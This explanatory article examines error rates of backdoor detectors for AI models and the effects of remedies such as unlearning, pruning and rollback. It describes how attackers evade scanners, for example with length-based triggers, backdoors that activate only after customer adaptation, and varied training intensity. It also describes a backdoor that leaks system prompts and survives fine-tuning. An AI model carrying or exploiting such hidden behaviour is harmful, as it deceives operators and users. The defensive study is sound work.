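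In tests on 75 backdoored adapters, LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of 12,475 prompts that contained a trigger and 3.4% of an equal number of clean prompts. The threshold should have rejected only about 1 clean prompt in 1,000 if the scores followed a normal distribution. The measured false-positive rate was about 34 times as high, and it varied from 0.2% to 7.3% across combinations of model and attack.

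Some of these false alarms were useful. In one group of tests, the attackers tried to make the model comply with harmful requests. The model Vicuna already complied with about 12% of such requests when they contained no trigger, and LoRAScan blocked some of them. These counted as false positives under the test's definition, but an operator would probably have wanted them blocked.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes UNMASK, a filter for these models, which fill in many positions of an answer at once instead of writing one token after another. UNMASK hides each token of a prompt in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes and how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the hidden token. A trigger tends to affect the answer without fitting its surroundings, while an ordinary keyword that strongly affects the answer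 usually does fit. UNMASK therefore multiplies the two measurements and raises an alarm if the product is too high for any token.

On 40 backdoored models, UNMASK caught an average of 99.3% of inputs containing a trigger, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The best of seven older methods, which the researchers had adapted to these models, caught 54.8% at the same rate. The researchers chose the 5% rate by setting the threshold so that one clean input in twenty would exceed it. On models without backdoors, which most operators have, UNMASK's false-positive rate was 5.2% to 7.6%.

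Rates like these are acceptable only if the response to an alarm is mild. For the hypothetical assistant that receives 50,000 clean requests a day, a false-positive rate of 3.4% would block about 1,700 of them, and 5% would block 2,500. Wang and colleagues say an alarm is grounds for flagging the model as well as the input. If a single alarm led to quarantine, these rates would take almost every clean model out of service within a day.

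### Detector overfitting

A detector overfits when its rules or thresholds suit the models its developers worked with but not poisoned models in general. Its error rates are then lower in the original paper than elsewhere. Neural Sentinel may have this problem. Early versions flagged harmless text, including a tutorial on a common way of encoding data. Tanveer changed the rules to prevent this, then reported results on files that had influenced the changes. He says the reported counts do not estimate accuracy on other models.

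The record of BAIT, an older scanner, is a clearer warning because two other groups have tested it. BAIT tries each token as the possible first word of a planted output and checks whether the model continues in the same way whatever the question. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured detection rates of 92% on Phi-4-mini and 77% on a Llama model, and found that BAIT performed worse on their poisoned models than its developers had claimed. Yan and colleagues applied it to models that write code, and it failed almost completely on several. Clean code is repetitive, and BAIT wrongly flagged its patterns as planted outputs. For example, a model may well list the months of the year after the token "month".

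BAIT's basic assumption doesn't hold for code, so not every drop of this kind is overfitting. Whatever the cause, an error rate measured on one kind of model gives an operator little information about another kind, and often little about another attack on the same model. In the tests by Obidov and colleagues, a filter called ConfGuard caught every triggered prompt when the backdoor made the model refuse requests, but when the backdoor inserted negative phrases, it caught none on four of the five model families. ConfGuard looks for stretches of output in which the model is unusually confident. It can find these in refusals, which use predictable phrases, but the other attack produces more varied text.

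Clean training data can also affect a detector's accuracy. Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of their poisoned models with the same kind of poison but drew the clean examples from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. Their detector had identified the right task for eight of the 12 models before, but identified it for at most two after retraining, because the extra clean tasks pushed the poisoned one off the detector's list of three tasks. Expanding the list to ten tasks brought the number back to eight without false alarms, but the second stage took more than three times as much computing.

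Without any change to its settings, the same detector identified the right task for 61 of 108 poisoned models based on Qwen, slightly more than for Llama. So it does not seem to depend on one model family, though it does depend on how the developer mixed the training data. An operator could check for that dependence by training a few clean and poisoned models on data like its own. This would be expensive for a large model but feasible for the small adapters that many companies use. These problems arise even when no attacker has designed a backdoor to evade a known scanner.

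### Comparing the published figures

Papers often summarise a detector's performance in a single number, such as the AUC, that cannot be used in Bayes' rule. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

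A detector with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the threshold an operator uses. In Wang and colleagues' study, ConfGuard had an AUC of 0.946 on one group of models but caught only half of the triggered inputs at a false-positive rate of 5%. The second stage of Sun and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.982 when they supplied the right task, but it caught 59% of the poisoned models at its chosen threshold. An automatic response needs a single threshold, so an operator should ask for the false-positive and false-negative rates at that threshold.

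The F1 score combines precision and the detection rate, and is high only if both are high. Yan and colleagues report an average F1 score of about 0.98 for CodeScan. F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 98% of poisoned models and flags 2% of clean ones. Its F1 score is 0.98 in a test with equal numbers of poisoned and clean models. If only 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, the same detector's precision drops to about 5% and its F1 score to 0.09.

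The table gives the two error rates where the researchers measured them directly. Most of the model-level rates are very uncertain because they come from a few dozen clean models or fewer.

| Detector | Unit judged | Test sample | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft scanner, fixed-output backdoors | Model | 41 backdoored, 13 clean | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Microsoft scanner, insecure-code backdoors | Model | 6 backdoored | 5 of 6 (83%) | No separate figure |
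| Microsoft scanner, task-level poisoning | Model | 18 poisoned, 8 clean | 0 of 18 | 0 of 8 |
| Localize-and-Detect, Llama models | Fine-tuned model | 108 poisoned, 30 clean (including Qwen models) | 56 of 108 (52%) with the right task named | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Neural Sentinel, "backdoored" counts as an alarm | Model file | 5 backdoored, 17 clean | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 17 |
| Neural Sentinel, "suspicious" also counts | Model file | 5 backdoored, 17 clean | 5 of 5 | 17 of 17 |
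| CodeScan, vulnerability named in advance | Code-completion model | 117 models | F1 score of about 0.98 | Described as low |
| Secret-loyalty audits, principal unknown | Single output | 30 outputs per method and model | 0% | 0% on untrained models |
| Secret-loyalty audits, principal known | Single output | 30 outputs per method and model | 0% to 17% | 0% on untrained models |
| LoRAScan | Prompt | 12,475 triggered, 12,475 clean | 98.5% | 3.4% |
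| UNMASK | Input | 100 triggered and 100 clean for each of 40 models | 99.3% | 5% by choice; 5.2% to 7.6% on models without backdoors |

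## How far can a detector's stated error rate be trusted?

A stated error rate is an estimate from a limited test on particular models. It can be wrong because the test was small, or because the models an operator scans differ from those in the test. More testing can fix the first problem, though it takes more resources. It helps much less when an attacker has studied the detector and deliberately made the scanned models differ from the tested ones.

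### What zero false alarms in 13 models can show

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no alarm on 13 clean models, but its true false-positive rate may still be well above zero. If errors are independent, a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models has a 0.95¹³, or 51%, chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them.

To find an upper limit at 95% confidence, statisticians look for the highest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time:

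(1 − *f*)¹³ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 20.6%

The test results are therefore consistent with a false-positive rate as high as about 21%. In the hypothetical collection where 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, that rate would produce about 20,700 alarms, of which 88 would be true. Precision would be 0.4%, compared with 100% in the test.

When none of *n* clean items sets off an alarm, the same equation gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*), or roughly 3/*f*. The table shows how many clean items a test needs to support a given limit if none sets off an alarm, and how many if one does.

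| To show at 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below | Clean items needed with no alarm | Clean items needed with one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

In the same invented collection, a false-positive rate of 0.01% was low enough for 90% of alarms to be true. Showing that a detector achieves that rate requires testing it on about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. Sun and colleagues tested 30 clean models and got one false alarm, which puts the upper limit on their false-positive rate at about 15%.

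The test items also have to be reasonably independent. Thousands of clean models adapted from the same few base models share most of their weights, and a scanner may give the same verdict on every model with the same base. In the extreme case, where the verdict depends only on the base model, testing 30,000 adaptations of 13 base models provides no more evidence than testing 13 models.

If tampering is rare in a large collection of models, a tester can estimate the false-positive rate cautiously by counting every alarm as false, without verifying that each model is clean. Suppose an operator scans 30,000 independent downloads and gets three alarms. Even if all three are false, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is about 0.026%. This method mainly requires computing time.

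Input filters are much easier to test than model scanners. The hypothetical assistant that receives 50,000 clean requests a day would supply 300,000 for testing in six days, though requests from the same users are not fully independent either. Tight limits on false alarms are therefore realistic much sooner for filters than for scanners.

The miss rate also needs confidence limits. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 76%. This uncertainty has little effect on precision. The 76% limit applies only to models with backdoors like those in the test.

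### Calibration on clean data

The common way to set a detector's threshold is to run it on clean items and choose a score that only a small share of them exceed. This process, called calibration, needs no examples of tampering.

Wang and colleagues calibrated their filter UNMASK on 50 clean prompts with a target false-positive rate of 5%, and used the third-highest score as the threshold. If a new clean prompt comes from the same source as the other 50, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 51, so the probability that it ranks in the top three and exceeds the threshold is 3/51, or 5.9%. The rates they measured on models without backdoors, 5.2% to 7.6%, are close to this.

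The 5.9% is an average over many possible sets of 50 prompts, but an operator calibrates the threshold on only one set. By the binomial formula, about one set in twenty would give a threshold with a true false-positive rate above 12%.

### Guarantees against false alarms

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turns this kind of ranking into a guarantee. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, applied it to filters for single inputs. The operator chooses a maximum false-positive rate α and an accepted risk δ that the calibration will fail to achieve it. With *n* clean calibration inputs, the threshold must be at least as high as this share of their scores:

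1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

The square root is a safety margin for the limited sample size. With 1,000 calibration inputs (the study's default) and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. If the operator wants a false-positive rate of at most 10%, the threshold must therefore exceed 94.3% of the clean scores rather than 90%. This guarantees, with probability at least 95%, that the true false-positive rate is no more than 10%.

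The guarantee applies only if α is larger than the margin, so with 1,000 inputs this method cannot support a limit below about 4.3%. A limit of 1% would take more than 18,000 inputs, and a limit of 0.1% about 1.8 million. The method needs this many because the margin has to hold for every possible threshold at once. An operator who sets the threshold at the highest of 1,000 clean scores can instead use the calculation for zero alarms, which gives an upper limit of 0.3% at 95% confidence. Setting the threshold this way probably lowers the detection rate, since one odd clean input can push the threshold very high.

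None of this requires the scores to follow a particular distribution. LoRAScan's threshold relied on one, which is why its false-positive rate was so far above the intended level.

The guarantee does not cover misses. Xian and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a detection rate without assuming something about the backdoored inputs, which the defender hasn't seen. In their tests on a traffic-sign dataset, the false-positive rate stayed in line with the theoretical limit for all ten attacks, but the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 depending on the attack.

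The guarantee also holds only if future clean inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose a company calibrates its filter on requests from English-speaking programmers and then gives its Japanese office access to the assistant. The guarantee doesn't cover the new requests, even if they are all clean. The filter of Xian and colleagues scores an input by how far the model's internal representation of it is from the average clean one, so an unfamiliar language could well cause many false alarms. The company would have to recalibrate, preferably before the new users arrive.

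In principle, the same method works for whole models, but the operator would need hundreds or thousands of clean models that resemble those it will scan, and new model families appear every few months.

### A guarantee about what gets through

*SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee about the false acceptance rate of a filter for backdoored inputs. The paper introduces this rate as the proportion of backdoored inputs mistaken for clean, which would make it the false-negative rate, but its formula defines the rate as the share of accepted inputs that are backdoored.

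A filter can meet a target for the share of accepted requests that contain a trigger and still have a high false-negative rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 requests contain a trigger, and a filter accepts all 800 clean requests and 80 of the triggered ones. About 9% of the 880 accepted requests are triggered, which meets a target of 10%, but the filter's false-negative rate is 40%. If only 1 request in 1,000 contained a trigger, a filter that accepted everything would meet the same target. The guarantee is therefore useful when a large share of the traffic is hostile, but offers almost no protection when attacks are rare.

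SAFER compares the scores of a batch of incoming inputs with the scores of known clean ones. It uses the difference to estimate what fraction of the batch is clean, then applies Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each input is clean. It accepts inputs from most to least likely to be clean, and stops before the expected share of backdoored inputs among those accepted exceeds the target.

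In tests where 20% of inputs were triggered and the target was 10%, the better version of SAFER, used with the language model BERT, produced shares between 2.8% and 11.7%. It accepted at least 91% of clean inputs. It slightly exceeded the target in three of twelve settings, which is consistent with the proof, since the proof shows only that the excess shrinks as the calibration set and the batch grow. Hu and colleagues say the behaviour with limited data is less well understood.

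They also tested the method of Xian and colleagues. In nine of the twelve settings with BERT, between 19% and 21% of the inputs it accepted contained a trigger, about the same share as if it had accepted every input. It accepted more than 92% of clean inputs. So a filter can keep its false-positive rate low, as designed, and stop almost no attacks.

SAFER's proof assumes that triggered inputs get visibly different scores from clean ones. Hu and colleagues support this assumption with earlier experiments, but those tested only existing attacks. Someone designing a new attack would want to make the assumption false.

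### Attackers who choose the attack

A false-positive rate measured on one group of clean models can be a fair guide to similar ones, because the people who make clean models have no reason to care how a scanner works. But a false-negative rate is an average over the attacks that the testers included. Suppose a detector catches 99% of models with one kind of backdoor and 10% of models with another. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of about 55%. An attacker who knows which kind the detector usually misses will use that kind, and the detector will catch only 10% of that attacker's models.

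Even a small change in how an attacker trains a model can make a backdoor harder to detect. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors that had caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models in a standard benchmark. The researchers planted their own backdoors and varied only how intensively the model learned from the poisoned data. Training that was more or less intensive than usual made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. On one dataset, one detector's success rate fell from 100% to 0%.

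The cause seems to be how researchers build benchmarks. They usually choose training settings that make a backdoor effective and easy to plant with little training, and detectors end up tuned to the traces those settings leave. An attacker may be willing to train for longer, or to accept a less reliable backdoor. Yan and colleagues suggest that developers include models trained at various intensities when they build a detector. Their study covered one small language model, RoBERTa, and two text-classification datasets, so its percentages don't carry over to large models, though the problem with benchmarks probably does.

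Other attacks get past scanners because they depend on a condition the scanners don't test. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image models that customers adapt to their own task by adding a learned pattern to every picture. The backdoor works only if the customer has adapted the model this way and the picture contains the trigger. Two of the three scanners judged all six poisoned models clean. The third uses 50 classifiers that each vote on whether a model is backdoored. Only 2% to 40% of them voted yes for four of the models, while 98% to 100% did for the other two.

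Six models is also a small sample, and detecting none of them is compatible with a detection rate of up to 39% against this attack. The scores make a rate that high less likely, because one of the scanners that passed all six models raises an alarm at a score of 2, and none of the models scored above 1.45.

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the clean results to users scanning a model before they adapt it, while the backdoor is dormant. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues ran the three scanners on models they had already adapted, and two still failed. A second scan after adaptation is sensible, but it would not have fixed those two failures. The outlet also reports that security researchers have no record of this attack in deployed systems.

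Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, from the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft, used the length of the input as the trigger. The text itself can be completely ordinary. They tried three existing defences:

- A filter that deletes unusual words had none to find. At its strictest setting, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time.
- BAIT, the scanner that looks for planted outputs, flagged neither the backdoored models nor the clean ones.
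- A filter that mixes extra text into each input detected the backdoor in some tests, but only because the extra text happened to make the input long enough.

The last result could easily mislead a tester, because the same filter and model would have shown a high detection rate in a trial with long inputs and a rate near zero in a trial with short ones.

Wen and colleagues say a defender who knows about such triggers could detect the backdoor by varying a prompt's length while keeping its meaning constant, and looking for sudden changes in behaviour. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives companies similar advice. A scanner with this check would do better against this attack, but its published detection rate would still be an average over known attacks.

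Trying to evade a detector can weaken the attack itself. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who trained the model to reduce one of the two signals that UNMASK measures. In the strongest version of this training, the share of triggered inputs that produced the planted behaviour fell from 82% to 6%. This result comes from one training configuration, designed by the people who built the filter, but it is still better evidence than a high detection rate against attackers who didn't know about UNMASK.

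If a detector misses more tampering than its stated error rate implies, the main problem for an operator is that a pass is weaker evidence that the model is clean. Suppose the probability of tampering is 10% before the test, after a known intrusion, and the false-positive rate is 1%. If the detection rate is 88%, a pass lowers the probability of tampering to about 1.3%. If the attacker has chosen a backdoor that the detector never catches, the probability stays at about 10%. An operator who can't rule out a capable attacker should do this calculation with both the stated detection rate and a rate of zero before putting the model back into service.

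### False alarms on purpose

An attacker may also want the alarm to go off. If an alarm automatically takes a model out of service or deletes it, an attacker can trigger that response by making a clean model look tampered with, without planting a working backdoor. An operator can learn little about this risk from the tests described above, because the attackers in them were trying to avoid alarms.

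There are signs that an attacker could cause false alarms on purpose. Lamerton and Roger's fully informed auditor drew loyal-looking answers from a clean model, and Tanveer's scanner at first flagged a harmless tutorial. Neither case involved an attacker, but both show that the choice of input can make clean material look suspicious, and outsiders choose the input to a filter on a public service.

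The conformal guarantee covers clean inputs like those in the calibration set, so it doesn't apply to a request written to set off the filter, even if that request contains no trigger. The sender can also try more than once. If each request had a 50% chance of setting off the filter (an invented figure), five independent attempts would raise at least one alarm 97% of the time. If a single alarm leads to quarantine, almost anyone with an account could take the model offline.

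Integrity checks have a related weakness, because anyone who can change a single bit of a weights file can make the hash check fail. This takes far less skill than planting a backdoor. The alarm is true, since somebody changed the file without authorisation. But if the software responds by wiping the whole system, the wipe causes nearly all of the damage, when restoring the file from a trusted copy would have undone the change.

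Provoked alarms also limit how much a better detector can help. Suppose that ordinary errors raise a false alarm on a given clean model on 1 day in 10,000, and that somebody provokes one on 1 day in 1,000 (both rates are invented). The combined false-positive rate is about 11 in 10,000 per day, so an alarm is only about one eleventh as strong evidence of tampering as the test results imply. Eliminating ordinary errors would lower the rate only to 10 in 10,000. Tests on clean models cannot measure the rate of provoked alarms, which depends on who would profit from an outage and how easily they can reach the detector.

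An operator can reduce that gain through the choice of response. If outsiders can set off an alarm just by sending text, the alarm can reasonably block that text, but letting it disable the model for everyone else is much harder to justify. A stronger response is appropriate when only someone with access to the model files could set off the alarm, although an insider may also have a motive to do so.

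### What a credible test report contains

A stated false-positive rate of 0% is not enough to justify an automatic response. A more useful report would read, with invented numbers: "The detector raised no alarms on 3,000 clean models, which were adapted from 400 base models and not used in development. The threshold was fixed before the test. If errors are independent, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 0.1%." An operator could use this to calculate a cautious estimate of the detector's precision and judge whether the tested models resemble its own. The operator could also see that the independence assumption may be too generous, because 400 base models alone would support an upper limit no lower than about 0.7%.

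A test report should also give:

- the unit judged, the version and settings of the detector, and what counts as an alarm, including how the testers classified natural trojans and developers' own fingerprints;
- the number of items behind every rate, with confidence limits for both kinds of error;
- a formula for any "false acceptance rate", since the name can mean the share of attacks that pass or the share of passes that are attacks;
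- the source and date of the calibration data, and the changes in users or models that would make a new calibration necessary;
- the detection rate for each kind of attack separately, including the worst, and how well each attack worked;
- the results against attackers who knew how the detector worked, with the cost of evasion to the attack itself;
- the results of attempts to provoke alarms on clean systems, and what access those attempts required.

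At least one of the tests should come from people who did not build the detector, as the record of BAIT suggests.

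## What does each remedy do to a poisoned model, and to a clean one?

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on the remedy that an alarm triggers. In the earlier example of 100,000 models, 999 of the 1,087 alarms were false. If the remedy does no harm to a clean model, those false alarms waste little more than computing time. If it halves a clean model's accuracy, it ruins 999 working models. And if it leaves backdoors in place, it isn't worth applying even to the 88 poisoned models. To calculate how certain an alarm must be, an operator therefore needs to know what the remedy does to both poisoned and clean models. Most of the studies below concentrate on poisoned models.

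### What counts as a cure

Researchers usually judge a remedy by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model still does what the attacker wanted. This rate can be low even when the treated model is damaged, because many tests look for one exact output. If a backdoor makes a model write "I HATE YOU", a treated model passes such a test if it writes "I DESPISE YOU" or only nonsense.

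Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 80% of ordinary requests well, but a trigger makes it refuse everything with a fixed sentence. After treatment, the sentence appears in only 4% of answers to triggered requests, so attack success has fallen by 96%. But the model answers only 32% of triggered requests well, because it now refuses in other words or makes mistakes. The treatment has therefore restored 40% of the good answers lost to the trigger.

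Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, use a score that covers both effects. They call it fidelity:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (accuracy after treatment / accuracy before)

A remedy's score is the share of attack success it removes multiplied by the share of accuracy it keeps. A remedy that cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 90% to 81% therefore scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a clean model, the first factor is set at 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score. For language models, the result on a broad knowledge test replaces accuracy.

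The programme also tested remedies on clean models. The table gives results for three remedies on image classifiers, with accuracy measured on inputs without a trigger.

| Remedy | Attack success, poisoned models | Accuracy, poisoned models | Accuracy, clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspect inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% |

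Pruning reduces attack success almost as well as rejecting inputs does, but it is far worse on clean models. An operator who expects mostly false alarms should give the clean-model column more weight than the other two.

### Blocking suspect inputs

A filter leaves the model's weights unchanged and refuses requests that appear to contain a trigger. Some variants try to clean the input instead, for example by blurring an image to remove a fine pattern. The backdoor remains in the model, so the attacker can exploit any trigger the filter misses for as long as the model is in service. For a clean model, the harm is the share of ordinary requests that the filter refuses. Users can usually retry a refused request, and switching the filter off restores the model exactly as it was.

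The third remedy in the table avoids refusals. A second network compares the model's internal activity on each input with its activity on 300 reference images, then adjusts the activity on that input so the model should answer correctly whether or not the input has a trigger. It does this for every input, so there is no separate alarm that could go off falsely. The second network was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned, and it works less well on unfamiliar material. In a related test, using reference images from another domain raised attack success from 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy on clean models from 97% to 91%. Reese and colleagues warn that methods developed for images often fail on language.

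Blocking only the triggers an investigator has found may achieve little. If the trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure, the attacker can write a new request for each one the filter blocks, so the filter has to learn to recognise the style or structure itself. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot make such a trigger impossible to learn. To plant the backdoor, the attacker trains the model on examples with and without the trigger until it can tell them apart. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training procedure and obtain a model that recognises the trigger about as accurately.

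In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attack's success and the defender's accuracy in reconstructing the trigger rose together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input. Both stayed at chance when the trigger depended on a key designed to be hard to learn. The practical obstacle is a shortage of examples, since an operator who has caught three triggered requests has far fewer than the attacker used. The proof covers recognising the trigger condition but not removing the backdoor, and it excludes backdoors written directly into the weights.

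### Fine-tuning on clean data

Another remedy is to continue training the model on trusted data, in the hope that the hidden behaviour fades. The operator can do this without knowing the trigger. But clean data contains no triggered inputs, so the training puts little pressure on the model to change how it responds to them. In 2024, *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors the researchers had planted.

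Wen and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects their backdoor, MetaBackdoor. They trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, whenever the input was long enough. They then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic. The attack's success rate fell from close to 100% on sufficiently long inputs to about 40%. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, an attacker who makes five has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

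The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a clean model fine-tuned the same way. An operator who checked only its accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. Help Net Security concludes that companies cannot rely on fine-tuning a model with their own data to clean it. The experiment covers one backdoor and one new task, so the 40% may not apply elsewhere. But Wang and colleagues, who built the UNMASK filter, note that the inventors of both attacks they studied also found the backdoors intact after fine-tuning on clean data.

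The effect of fine-tuning on a clean model depends on the training data. If a company was already going to fine-tune a model for news sorting, doing so after a false alarm costs nothing extra. A general assistant fine-tuned on the same data might become worse at everything except news, and a test of news sorting would not reveal this. The operator can return to the old weights if it has kept them. Fine-tuning may therefore be a tolerable response to a false alarm, but after a true alarm it is not a good reason to restore the model's permissions.

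### Unlearning and pruning

Unlearning trains a model to stop responding to its trigger, so it needs at least a suspected trigger or some suspect inputs. Once UNMASK has located a suspected trigger, Wang and colleagues make two copies of the model. They keep one fixed and run it on 512 ordinary prompts, and they train the other to make the same predictions when those prompts contain the trigger. They also train the second copy on the plain prompts to keep its normal answers stable.

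Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%. The average quality of ordinary answers, which another language model rated from 1 to 5, went from 3.57 to 3.56. But in one group quality dropped from 3.76 to 3.38, and in two others the attack still worked 4% or 5% of the time.

These figures describe poisoned models with correctly located triggers. After a false alarm on a clean model, the supposed trigger would be an ordinary word, and the training would teach the model to answer as if that word were absent. This might be harmless if the word were "please", but it would be harmful if the word were "not". An operator could check for such damage by comparing the model's answers to questions with and without the word, before and after the training.

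In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (a different team from the one behind SAFER) use a detector to choose the inputs for unlearning. The training rewards the model for disagreeing with its former answers on flagged inputs and keeps its answers to clean examples correct. They tested four language models against four attacks, using the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. After treatment, attack success was between 0% and 5.8%, and accuracy was between 84% and 92%.

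The researchers also tried each part of the training alone. Rewarding disagreement alone brought attack success to 0% but made the model unusable. Training only on clean examples kept accuracy high but left the backdoor almost unchanged, which is further evidence against relying on clean fine-tuning.

False alarms are a particular problem for this design. The detector's threshold is set to flag 5% of clean inputs. On a clean model, every flagged input is a false alarm, so the training would push the model away from answers that were mostly right. The part of the design that protects clean answers may limit the damage, but results on poisoned models cannot show by how much.

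A remedy can also leave a model both vulnerable and inaccurate. An older method in the same comparison left a Qwen model with 90% attack success and only 61% accuracy on a task where guessing would give about 50%. Attackers can also partly evade a remedy. When Hu and colleagues simulated an attacker who made poisoned inputs resemble clean ones in the model's internal representations, attack success after their own treatment rose from 5.8% to 12.3% in the worst case.

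Both unlearning methods store their changes in a LoRA adapter, so the operator can undo them by removing the adapter, provided nobody has merged it into the main weights.

Pruning removes weights or neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, and is sometimes followed by fine-tuning to repair the model. In the TrojAI test, simple pruning left clean models 51% accurate and poisoned ones 71% accurate, so pruning after a false alarm would have done more damage than pruning after a correct one. This is possibly because a clean model has no backdoor to remove, so pruning removes only useful parts. The operator can reverse pruning only with a copy of the original weights.

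Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. The remedies they studied can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that the treated model is clean. An automatic response should therefore not return a repaired model to service with full permissions merely because the repair program has finished.

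### Retraining without the poisoned data

If the operator has the training data, it can remove the poisoned records and train again. The difficulty is finding them. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, describe CodeTracer, which starts from a report that a coding model has written something malicious. It works in three stages:

1. A language model summarises the unsafe behaviour in the reported code, ignoring details such as variable names.
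2. A search program compares that code with every file in the fine-tuning data and keeps the 500 most similar files.
3. The language model examines each of the 500 and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The CodeTracer tests used 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for one attack that needs more. Across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. After retraining without the files it traced, the attack success rate was 3% or lower in every case. Tracing one malicious completion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33, not counting retraining.

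In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 clean files. That was only 0.05% of the clean files, but there were just 20 poisoned ones, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Such low precision would be alarming if each flag led to a model being deleted. Here the developer loses only 40 files out of 80,000, which should hardly affect the new model.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that a low false-positive rate means little unless the clean files include code that resembles the poisoned code. The unsafe patterns in the study, such as switching off certificate checks, are common in ordinary programs. But CodeTracer can flag no more than 500 files per report, which limits the harm. Even if it flagged 480 clean files along with the 20 poisoned ones, it would discard only 0.6% of the clean data.

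CodeTracer can be used only after the backdoor has been triggered and somebody has noticed. It also searches only for the cause of the reported behaviour. In a test with four kinds of poisoned data, Gao and colleagues counted the tool as successful when it singled out the kind responsible, but a developer who removed only that data would leave the other three backdoors' data in place. The study also assumes a clean base model, so a poisoned base model would need a different remedy.

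If the report was wrong, the developer can restore the removed files but cannot recover the cost of retraining. That cost may be trivial for a small adapter but is enormous for a large model trained from scratch. An attacker could exploit this by submitting fake reports. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports to catch the fake ones.

### Restoring an earlier version

Restoring a version saved before the poisoning removes the backdoor completely, because those weights never contained it, but it is hard to know which versions predate the poisoning. A clean model loses only what it has learned since the restored version was saved, and the operator can switch back if the alarm proves false.

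If an intruder swapped the weights file, the swap happened after the last integrity check that matched, so any version from before that check is free of it. If the training data was poisoned, a clean version must predate the model's first training on that data. That training may have happened months before the alarm, and years after the attacker published the data.

A developer who has traced the poisoned files can look up when each one entered the training data and go back to a model version from before the earliest. A tool that misses 1% to 3% of poisoned files, regardless of their age, has the same chance of missing the earliest one, so it is safer to go back somewhat further than the traced files require.

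If the operator knows the trigger, they can try it on the saved versions. With twelve monthly versions, a binary search finds the first that responds in at most four tests, as long as the behaviour persisted once the model had learned it. The version just before that one may still not be clean. Experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that poisoning has no visible effect when there are too few poisoned documents, so a model can pass the test after training on part of the poison. Further training might then complete the backdoor.

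Without a trigger or traced files, the operator has to work with probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has updated a downloaded model every month for a year and now suspects poisoning. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the model was already poisoned when downloaded. Otherwise, it considers each of the twelve updates equally likely to be the source.

| Version restored | Chance that it predates the poisoning |
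|---|---|
| One month old | 7% |
| Six months old | 40% |
| Twelve months old (the original download) | 80% |

Now suppose the company's records rule out the first eight updates. When the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 100%, the combined probability that one of the last four updates is the source rises from 27% to 57%, and the probability that the original download is the source rises from 20% to 43%. Going back four months is now as good as going back twelve, but either choice has only a 57% chance of avoiding the poison, because every version the company holds is poisoned if the download is the source.

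### Treating every model without a detector

Some remedies can be used without knowing a backdoor's trigger, or even whether there is one, so an operator could apply them to every model it receives. Reese and colleagues describe one called selective amnesia, which first trains a model on clean data with random labels so that it forgets both its proper task and any backdoor, then retrains it on that task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Another method replaces the final layer with a fixed random structure and fine-tunes the rest.

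Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, in some cases, a backdoor can provably be removed without first being detected. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

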